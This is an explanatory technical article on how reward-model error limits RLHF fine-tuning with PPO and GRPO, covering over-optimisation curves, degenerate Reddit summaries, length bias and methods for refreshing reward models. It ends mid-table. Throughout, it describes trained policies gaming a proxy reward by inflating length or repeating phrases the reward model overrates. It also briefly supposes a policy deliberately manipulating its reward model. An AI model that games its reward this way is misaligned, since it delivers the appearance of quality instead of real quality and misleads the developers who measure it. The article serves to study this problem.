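# How reward-model quality limits PPO fine-tuning for long-form text

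## How a reward model steers training on long text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to write text that people prefer. Human judges compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and they call the score a proxy reward because it stands in for the text's true quality, which nobody can compute directly.

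PPO fine-tuning works only to the extent that the reward model's score tracks the quality of the text. Over-optimisation occurs when training continues past the point where a higher score still brings better text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy does improve by the measure used in training, but that measure no longer tracks the goal. Long-form text, which ranges from a paragraph to many thousands of words, gives the score more room to diverge from quality.

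### From comparisons to a score

The usual form of the pipeline comes from two OpenAI projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended it to a broad mix of requests and used it to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from customers trying earlier versions in Playground, OpenAI's web interface to its models, and labellers wrote the rest.

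Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write examples of good responses, and the model learns to reproduce them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Labellers then compare several responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

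The reward model begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Its developers remove the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and fit one that outputs a single number, r. To train it they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

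P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the labeller preferred response W to response L, the training loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L))

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, most strongly when the reward model has the order wrong.

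This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Developers therefore have to set the zero point themselves. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss also does not ensure that a score of 2 means the same thing on different prompts.

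To test how well such scores generalise, the InstructGPT researchers split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicts a labeller's preferences about as well as another labeller would. Some of the wrong predictions reflect real disagreement between people, but PPO still treats the score as exact.

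### One PPO update

The last stage needs prompts and no labels. The policy writes a response y, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy to raise this quantity, in the form that Stiennon and colleagues give it:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the current policy and π₀(y|x) its probability under the starting model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it began, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two jobs: to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep its responses close to those the reward model met in training.

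The penalty tends to grow with length, because the log ratio between the policy's and the starting model's probabilities for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Suppose that β is 0.05, a value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used, and that the log ratio averages 0.05 per token. The penalty is then 0.1 for a 40-token summary and 1.0 for a 400-token answer. A penalty of 1.0 cancels the score advantage of a response that the reward model gives a 73% chance of being preferred to an alternative. The penalty measures only distance from the starting model, so a false sentence in that model's usual style adds almost nothing to it.

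*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO trains a language model, each token is one action, and the reward model scores the response only once it is complete.

In each update, the policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of every token the policy chose. The reward model reads each finished response and returns one number. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard rule, which assigns the entire score to the last token and zero to every other token. The KL penalty applies to each token separately. If a 400-token answer scores 1.2, the score doesn't show which tokens contributed to it.

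A value model fills the gap with an estimate. This is another network, commonly about as large as the policy, that takes in the response up to a given token and predicts the reward still to come. Write V(t) for its prediction just before token t and r(t) for any reward that token t receives. The surprise at token t is

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

If the prediction stands at 0.9 before a sentence and at 0.4 after it, the surprises within that sentence add up to −0.5, and the update will tend to make its tokens less likely. PPO combines each surprise with the later ones into an estimate of how much better or worse than expected the token turned out, its advantage:

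A(t) = δ(t) + λ δ(t+1) + λ² δ(t+2) + …

The usual setting is λ = 0.95. The prediction error at the last token, where the reward model's score arrives, then has a weight of 0.36 in the advantage of a token 20 places earlier and 0.006 in that of a token 100 places earlier. The score therefore influences the updates to most of a short summary, but in an answer of several hundred tokens, the update to the opening depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions.

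*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces one training failure to two choices carried over from chat models: setting λ to 0.95 and starting the value model as a copy of the reward model. On long chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, the outputs became shorter and then worse. Copying the reward model was part of the problem because a reward model learns to score complete responses, while a value model must score partial ones. *VAPO* (2025) trains the value model in advance, on responses from a fixed policy, and sets λ to 1 for the value model's own targets so that the final score reaches every token undiminished. Both papers study reasoning problems, so they provide no direct evidence about essays or stories, but λ has the same mathematical effect in any long output.

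Clipping comes last. Let ρ be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2 if ε = 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. The objective rises as the probability climbs to 0.12 and then goes flat, so there is nothing more to gain from that token in this batch. For a negative advantage the flat part begins at 0.08. A move in the wrong direction still counts in full. This lets PPO pass over the same batch several times without wrecking the policy: on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

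Clipping limits how much each update changes the policy, but many small updates in the same direction still add up to a large change. Neither clipping nor the KL penalty depends on whether the reward model's score is correct. PPO updates the policy and the value model during training but keeps the reward model fixed.

### GRPO

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that has no value model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes using GRPO to train a general model, states that the value model is typically the same size as the policy, so removing it saves a lot of memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives a second reason to remove it, which is that a value model is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward.

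For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the group supplies the baseline. Response i, with score R(i), has the advantage

A(i) = (R(i) − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO gives four responses with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and every token in a response gets the same advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a standard implementation that keeps the clipped objective and moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. Like much recent work, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) pairs this advantage formula with a checker that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Long-form prose rarely allows such a checker, so GRPO needs a learned reward there as much as PPO does.

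GRPO has no value model, so it gives every passage in an answer the same credit. If an answer scores above its group's average, training makes its false sentences more likely along with its true ones.

### Three faults in a score

Random error puts a reward model's score above or below the true quality with no pattern. For example, two equally good paraphrases of one answer might score 0.4 and 0.9. Systematic bias is error that depends on some feature of the text. Lambert gives the example of verbose, confident-sounding responses that score well but help no more than plainer ones. Bias can enter before the reward model is trained, because labellers may choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted.

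A reward model can also spread its scores too little, a separate fault that pairwise accuracy does not reveal. If it scores the better response only 0.01 above the worse one, the pair counts as correct, just as it would with a gap of 2. The size of the gap matters for PPO because a gain of 0.01 is too small to offset the penalty for even a slight move away from the starting model. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would not help much, since it would also multiply the random error. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that PPO worked well with reward models whose outputs had very different ranges, which suggests that the units are unimportant and that the gap between good and bad responses should be judged relative to the error.

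GRPO hides this fault because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Scores of 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 therefore produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the small gaps are mostly reward-model error, the update is just as large as it would be for real differences between the responses.

Random errors in a reward model may not cancel out over many samples, because a fixed model gives the same text the same score every time. If a hundred different people rate one paragraph, their individual lapses largely average away, but a hundred scores from the reward model all contain the same error. Suppose the model overrates a certain phrase. Responses with that phrase score above expectation, so the update makes the phrase more likely, and the reward model overrates it again in the next batch. Errors that differ from one text to the next partly cancel within a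 batch, but when an error is tied to something the policy can repeat, training makes the policy produce more of it. Lambert mentions a crude case in which policies repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

### Selecting on a noisy proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the loss to random error. Let X be the true quality of a response and Z an independent error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Measure both from their averages. Among responses whose proxy reward is p, the expected true quality is

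E(X given X + Z = p) = p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the slope of a regression of true quality, X, on the proxy. It equals their covariance divided by the variance of the proxy, and the covariance is Var(X) because the error is independent of X. A response with a high score is probably good, but error has probably raised its score too. The variances of X and the error determine how much each contributes on average.

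If quality has a variance of 4 and error a variance of 1 (invented figures), quality accounts for 4/5 of the variance in the score, and a response that scores 3 points above average is on average 2.4 points better in true quality. With the variances swapped, the fraction is 1/5 and the same score reflects a true gain of only 0.6. A reward model that spreads its scores too little also lowers this fraction. If it halves every true difference while the error variance stays at 1, the variance due to quality falls from 4 to 1, and quality accounts for 50% of the variance in the score instead of 80%.

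The formula assumes that quality is normally distributed and that the error is independent of quality. The error must also be normally distributed; if it is instead confined to a narrow range, the result is approximate. The formula describes selection from a fixed pool of responses, whereas PPO changes the pool as it trains. Within these limits, the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always goes with higher expected quality. Noise can reduce the gain in quality by as much as 99% or more, but it cannot make the text worse on average.

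Gao and colleagues used a simulated rater as the measure of true quality and found that quality rose and then fell as the proxy reward kept climbing. According to their formula, well-behaved noise doesn't explain the fall. The noise may instead have a different shape. If a few strange texts get enormous scores by accident, they will make up most of the highest-scoring texts. Their quality is only average, so the expected gain in quality shrinks back towards zero at the highest scores.

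Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a different cause, the policy moving outside the range of text where the patterns the reward model learned still hold. They expected this from their reasoning but did not isolate it in a separate test. They give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model may extend that rule to lengths where it no longer holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each additional 100 words beyond 300 lowers true quality by 0.1, but the reward model overestimates their effect by 0.3. The score then rises by 0.2 for every 100 words that make the answer worse, and PPO will keep adding words until the KL penalty outweighs the gain. The error depends on length, which the policy controls, so the formula's assumption of independence fails.

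### Why longer text is harder to score

If a 600-word answer makes thirty factual claims and gets two wrong, a labeller who prefers it to a rival answer provides only one bit of information about all thirty. Wu and colleagues argue that an overall preference conveys little information about a long output because it doesn't show which parts influenced the choice, and they cite earlier research in which annotators had trouble comparing texts with a mixture of flaws. If one answer is rambling but accurate and the other is concise but contains a false date, the label depends on how the labeller weighs rambling against error. The reward model trains on thousands of such labels as though every labeller weighed these flaws the same way.

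Flaws in long text can involve passages that are far apart, whereas the words in a 40-word summary are all close together. A character in a story may die in the second chapter and speak in the ninth, and each passage can be fluent on its own. A reward model that responds mainly to fluency will score the story well. The value model won't correct this, because its training targets come from the reward model's scores. If a contradiction doesn't lower those scores, the value model's predictions won't drop when one appears.

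Long responses also drift further from the comparison data. Each token shapes the ones that follow, so after several hundred tokens a small change in the policy can lead to text unlike anything in that data. This aggravates a weakness in the whole pipeline that Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call objective mismatch. Developers choose a reward model for its accuracy in ranking held-out pairs of responses from a fixed dataset, which they report usually peaks between 60% and 75%. PPO then trains the policy to increase the size of the reward model's score on text the policy itself produces, and evaluation of the finished policy uses a third measure. Nothing in the mathematics ties these three measures together, and Lambert and Calandra object to the common practice of treating a rising reward as proof of a better model. They consider a reward model good if its scores correlate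 with later evaluations, and that may not be the model on which a policy most easily reaches a high score.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and measures none of this, but the InstructGPT data show how the gap opens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that most of the comparisons involved responses from supervised policies and only some came from policies trained with PPO. The reward model therefore learned mainly from the kind of text the policy wrote before PPO began to change it. Fresh comparisons on the trained policy's responses would narrow the gap, but each round requires people to read the new responses in full, which takes more work as the text gets longer.

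## Summaries and simulated raters

Over-optimisation is easiest to see in short text, because people can read every output. Stiennon and colleagues looked for it in summaries of Reddit posts, each shorter than 48 tokens. They trained several policies against one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, weakening the KL penalty each time, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries written by the posts' authors. Policies that moved slightly away from the starting model improved. With weaker penalties, the reward model's score kept rising, but labellers liked the summaries less than it predicted. Eventually, higher scores went with summaries that labellers liked less.

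Penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave KL divergences from the starting model of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats (natural-log units), and one policy reached 250. Spread over 48 tokens, 19 nats means a typical token is about 1.5 times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model. At 250 nats, it is about 180 times as probable.

The policy at 250 nats wrote nearly the same summary for every post. One user complained that a landlord had left a fridge broken for a month, and the policy's summary opens "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". All eight published samples contain the triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass" and a closing plea with "pls". Stiennon and colleagues point out that the samples still give the rough gist of each post, so the policy kept the subject and filled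 the rest with phrases that the reward model overrated.

One of their tests suggests where the plea came from. They added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose users aren't asking for advice. A 1.3B reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time, while a 6.7B model did so only 26% of the time. Nobody trained a policy to confirm the link, but PPO could easily have exploited such a preference.

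The training data also help explain the failure. According to the project's tables, the reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Roughly 2,600 of them involved a policy trained with PPO, which had moved only 1.8 nats. Some other summaries came from best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and these reached 3.2 nats. The reward model therefore had no labels for the kind of text that policies wrote at 19 or 250 nats.

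Older metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary, fail in the same way. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to select for ROUGE, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with their reward models.

### A reward model in place of the judges

Each point on a curve like this needs a new set of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these by using a reward model as a simulated rater. They called this model, the 6B reward model from InstructGPT, the gold model and defined its score as true quality.

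The policy generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the margin. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against one proxy at a time, using PPO or best-of-n, and had the gold model score the output at each stage.

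They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore a gain of one standard deviation. They set the KL penalty to 0 in nearly all the PPO runs.

### Two fitted curves

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting model as d = √KL, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. These formulas fitted the gold score R:

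Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In each formula, α determines the early gain and β determines how fast the gain erodes, and the two methods have separate values of both. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial rather than deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then fit new results for up to 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the starting model, since its slope there is infinite.

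To find the PPO peak, set the slope to zero:

dR/dd = α − β log d − β = 0

log d\* = α/β − 1

d\* = exp(α/β − 1)

Putting log d\* back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R(d\*) = d\*(α − β(α/β − 1)) = βd\*

The gain disappears when log d = α/β, which is at e × d\*, or about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. In KL terms that is e², or 7.4 times as far. Invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4 give this curve:

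| d | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 6.5 | 42 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The curve is broad near its peak. Stopping training anywhere between 9 and 42 nats keeps at least 90% of the best possible gain, so a developer only needs to know roughly where the peak is. Beyond about 150 nats, the policy is worse than it was before training.

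For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). It falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In practice, nobody would draw enough samples to reach that point. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. If the peak were at 6 nats, erasing the gain would take 24 nats, or about 70 billion samples per prompt. PPO has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

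KL divergence is a poor way to compare PPO with best-of-n sampling, because PPO uses far more of it to reach the same gold score, and a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, though PPO began with a wider gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues had found that human judges rated PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally when their average rewards were equal, although the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point.

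### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results under both methods. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The distance of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest fall in β has a large effect. With α still at 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as greater robustness, which would mean that a larger reward model helps mainly by staying accurate further from its training data.

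More comparisons helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a Bradley–Terry loss of log 2, or 0.693, and lower is better. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 reached only 0.684, whereas a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reached 0.655, so longer training did not make up for a lack of distinct examples. Larger reward models needed almost as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the threshold. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, and Gao and colleagues say it may be an artefact of their set-up.

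They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Their results gave this only weak support. The rule would be convenient because held-out loss is easy to measure before any policy training.

A 6B policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2B policy and gained less from training, probably because it had less to fix. The gold scores of both policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not find the reward model's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, both small by present standards, and warned that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow their curves.

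### Stopping in time

Gao and colleagues compared KL penalties of different strengths, using a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model. At any given KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping an unpenalised run at that point. It also raised the proxy reward at each divergence without a matching rise in gold score, so the gap between the two widened.

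They caution that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, choosing a penalty is the same problem as choosing when to stop training, and the proxy reward can't guide either choice because it is still rising when true quality peaks. The developer needs to measure true quality occasionally, using human judges or some other source outside the training loop.

Many systems add several reward scores together, and a single stopping point may not suit any of them. For example, a fluency score might stop predicting quality early in training, while a relevance score remains useful for much longer. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) look for the score at which each component stops predicting quality, and make that score a constraint on training. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight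 that the algorithm adjusts during training, so the policy is no longer rewarded for raising a component's score past its limit but can still improve on the others.

Moskovitz and colleagues found that the right limits depend on how strongly the components correlate, so a developer can't set each limit by studying its component alone. They also offer a method that searches for the limits during a single training run. Any such search must compare policies on some measure of true quality, so the method makes better use of outside evaluation but still requires it.

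### Refreshing the reward model

Early stopping limits the damage from the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them. The alternative is to correct the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, even if it was trained on unlimited data. No reward model can match human preferences exactly everywhere, so training finds the best fit for the text in its dataset. Similarly, a straight line fitted to one side of a hill describes that slope well but keeps rising past the summit, however many measurements are taken from that slope. Once the policy's output has changed, the reward model that fits it best is different from the one trained at the start.

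The direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons on the policy's current output. The PPO formula of Gao and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k, and the gold score becomes

R = k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is βd log k. In the worked example, replacing the reward model once on the way to d = 4.5 would add 1.24 to a gold score of 1.79. The calculation assumes that every round has the same α and β and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption, and they expect the result to fail when k is large. The formula also leaves α unchanged, so new rounds would not reduce the loss from random error in the score.

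Stiennon and colleagues updated their reward model with about 17,600 new comparisons, including about 8,300 between summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The final 1.3B policy, trained on the updated reward model, moved 18 nats from its starting point, and labellers preferred its summaries to the references 61% of the time. The new labels probably helped, but the researchers also cleaned the data and adjusted the training settings between versions, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

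A reward model's accuracy on a trained policy's output is hard to interpret. The 6.7B reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs from a supervised policy and 62.3% of pairs from the policy trained with PPO. The labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%. The reward model could have been out of date, or the trained policy's summaries could have been closer in quality and so harder for anyone to rank.

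Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid new labels by giving the old ones different weights. In their method each pair counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy is to write it than the starting model was:

w = [π(W|x) / π₀(W|x)] × [π(L|x) / π₀(L|x)]

where W is the preferred response and L the other. If the current policy is three times as likely to write W and twice as likely to write L, the pair counts six times. The reward model then concentrates on the old comparisons that most resemble what the policy now writes.

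These weights become unstable for long responses because the ratio for a response is a product over its tokens. An average log ratio of 0.05 per token gives a ratio of nearly 500 million over 400 tokens, and a few pairs would then outweigh the rest of the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. After each round of 100,000 training samples, they also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of from the original starting model.

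The main tests of the method used Reddit summaries, with an 8B reward model as the simulated rater. The figures below are the percentages of prompts for which that rater scored the policy's summary above the reference.

| Policy | Standard training | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |

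The 6.9B policy used GRPO and the others used PPO. Only the first row averages several runs. Pythia 2.8B's 28-point gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a reward model, reached 64.8% with the same policy. On short chatbot answers, the gains were only about 3 points.

An ablation casts doubt on how much of the improvement comes from correcting the reward model. In single runs with the 1B policy, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the KL reference point while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining 4 points are no larger than the variation among runs with different degrees of flattening, which ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear pattern, so the evidence for reweighting is thin with weights this flat. Ackermann and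 colleagues also found that weakening the KL penalty in standard PPO doesn't match their method, so moving the reference point seems to do something that a smaller coefficient can't.

Another approach gives the reward model information about the policy. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed it the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a response. Their system, R2M, adds a small module that combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text, giving the hidden states more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this module and the final scoring layer, which adds little computation.

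The retraining uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as the winner of a comparison and the lowest-scoring response as the loser. A second term in the loss is meant to counter the way scores within a group bunch together late in training. This term standardises the scores before measuring their spread, so multiplying every gap by ten would leave it unchanged. In effect, it favours a pattern in which one response's score is far from the others.

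Huang and colleagues used GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each score with the average of the other responses to the same prompt. For summaries of at most 50 tokens, R2M raised the win rate under RLOO from 75.3% to 81.6%. In dialogue, with responses of up to 512 tokens, an 8B policy's win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 30.2% to 38.2%, and from 28.4% to 34.5% with the benchmark's length adjustment. Responses became shorter on average, so extra length doesn't explain the gain.

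The hidden states appear to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the length-adjusted figure fell to 25.4%, below ordinary RLOO. When they retrained the scoring layer on the reward model's own scores without the hidden states, dialogue improved slightly but the win rate for summaries dropped from 75.3% to 66.9%. This drop illustrates the risk of training a reward model on its own labels, since each retraining can widen an existing error. Huang and colleagues' argument that noise cancels out on average doesn't cover errors tied to a recurring feature of the text.

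They also report that the reward model's accuracy on the fixed test set of a preference dataset rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. This shows that the reward model improved in general, but not that it was more accurate on the policy's latest output. The policies trained with R2M moved further from their starting point and still did better on outside benchmarks, which is more direct evidence that the reward had remained useful.

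### What a simulated rater leaves out

Ackermann and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, measured quality mainly with another reward model, the gold model. This let them score as many responses as they liked and repeat an experiment exactly. It also meant the gold model's mistakes were treated as correct scores.

Gao and colleagues include the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" among their published examples. From ten samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 30,000 samples, it picked a dull definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The second answer was therefore better by the experiment's measure, though anyone who knows the riddle would say it was worse.

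Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The proxies and the gold model also have the same architecture and come from the same GPT-3 family of pretrained models, so they probably share some weaknesses. A policy that exploits a shared weakness raises both scores, so no drop appears on the graph. The decline might therefore begin earlier with human judges than the fitted curves suggest.

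Human labels are also less consistent than the gold model's, which always favoured the response with the higher gold score. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs, about the rate expected if each independently chose the worse response in one pair out of six. The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons is therefore likely to be too low for a reward model trained on human judgements, especially for long text, where responses are harder to compare.

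Some checks with other raters agree with the simulations. Stiennon and colleagues found the rise and fall with real labellers, so the general shape does not depend on a simulated rater. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves on WebGPT, a system that answers questions using web searches. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their summary experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small general-purpose language model, providing both the training labels and the final judgements. Their method had a win rate of 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO. No comparable set of human judgements supports the fitted values of α and β, so the formulas describe the shape of the curve more reliably than they predict the KL divergence at which a developer should stop.

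## Longer answers as a route to higher reward

A policy can usually make its answers longer more easily than it can make them more accurate, so when a reward model overrates length, PPO can easily raise reward by lengthening answers. Earlier RLHF researchers had noticed that outputs grew longer during training, but mostly treated this as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the rise in reward came from length.

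The comparisons came from three datasets. WebGPT has about 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, with human judges choosing the better one. Stack has 100,000 pairs from the technical question-and-answer site StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions, such as to be helpful or unhelpful. Answers average 169 tokens in WebGPT, 236 in Stack and 45 in RLCD, so the longest are only a few paragraphs.

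For each set, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then a policy, both based on the 7B Llama model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't just reflect that some questions need longer answers. The growth figures for Stack are probably too low, because the evaluation cut answers off at about 256 tokens and the trained policy's average length had reached that limit.

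### Splitting the gain in reward

To separate length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide. They then calculated the gain in reward at a fixed length:

non-length gain = Σ w(b) × [mean reward after PPO in bucket b − mean reward before PPO in bucket b]

Here w(b) is the share of all answers, from before and after training combined, that fall in length bucket b. Suppose that short answers have an average reward of 0 before training and 0.1 after it, while long answers average 1.0 and 1.1. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7 gain, or 14%, comes from higher reward at a fixed length.

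On WebGPT, factors other than length accounted for 0.02 of the 0.82 gain in reward, or about 2%. Their share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers could not get much longer. The WebGPT and Stack figures depend on few answers, since the lengths before and after training barely overlapped. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with three times the KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. The non-length shares were then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still accounted for more than 80% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

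This method divides up the reward but does not show whether the longer answers were better. Singhal and colleagues removed the reward model to investigate this.

### A reward based on length alone

Their replacement reward depends only on the number of tokens and a target length L:

R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For WebGPT, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 156 scores 1. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which are built on OpenAI's models, compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with mean answer length in tokens in brackets.

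| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a trained reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

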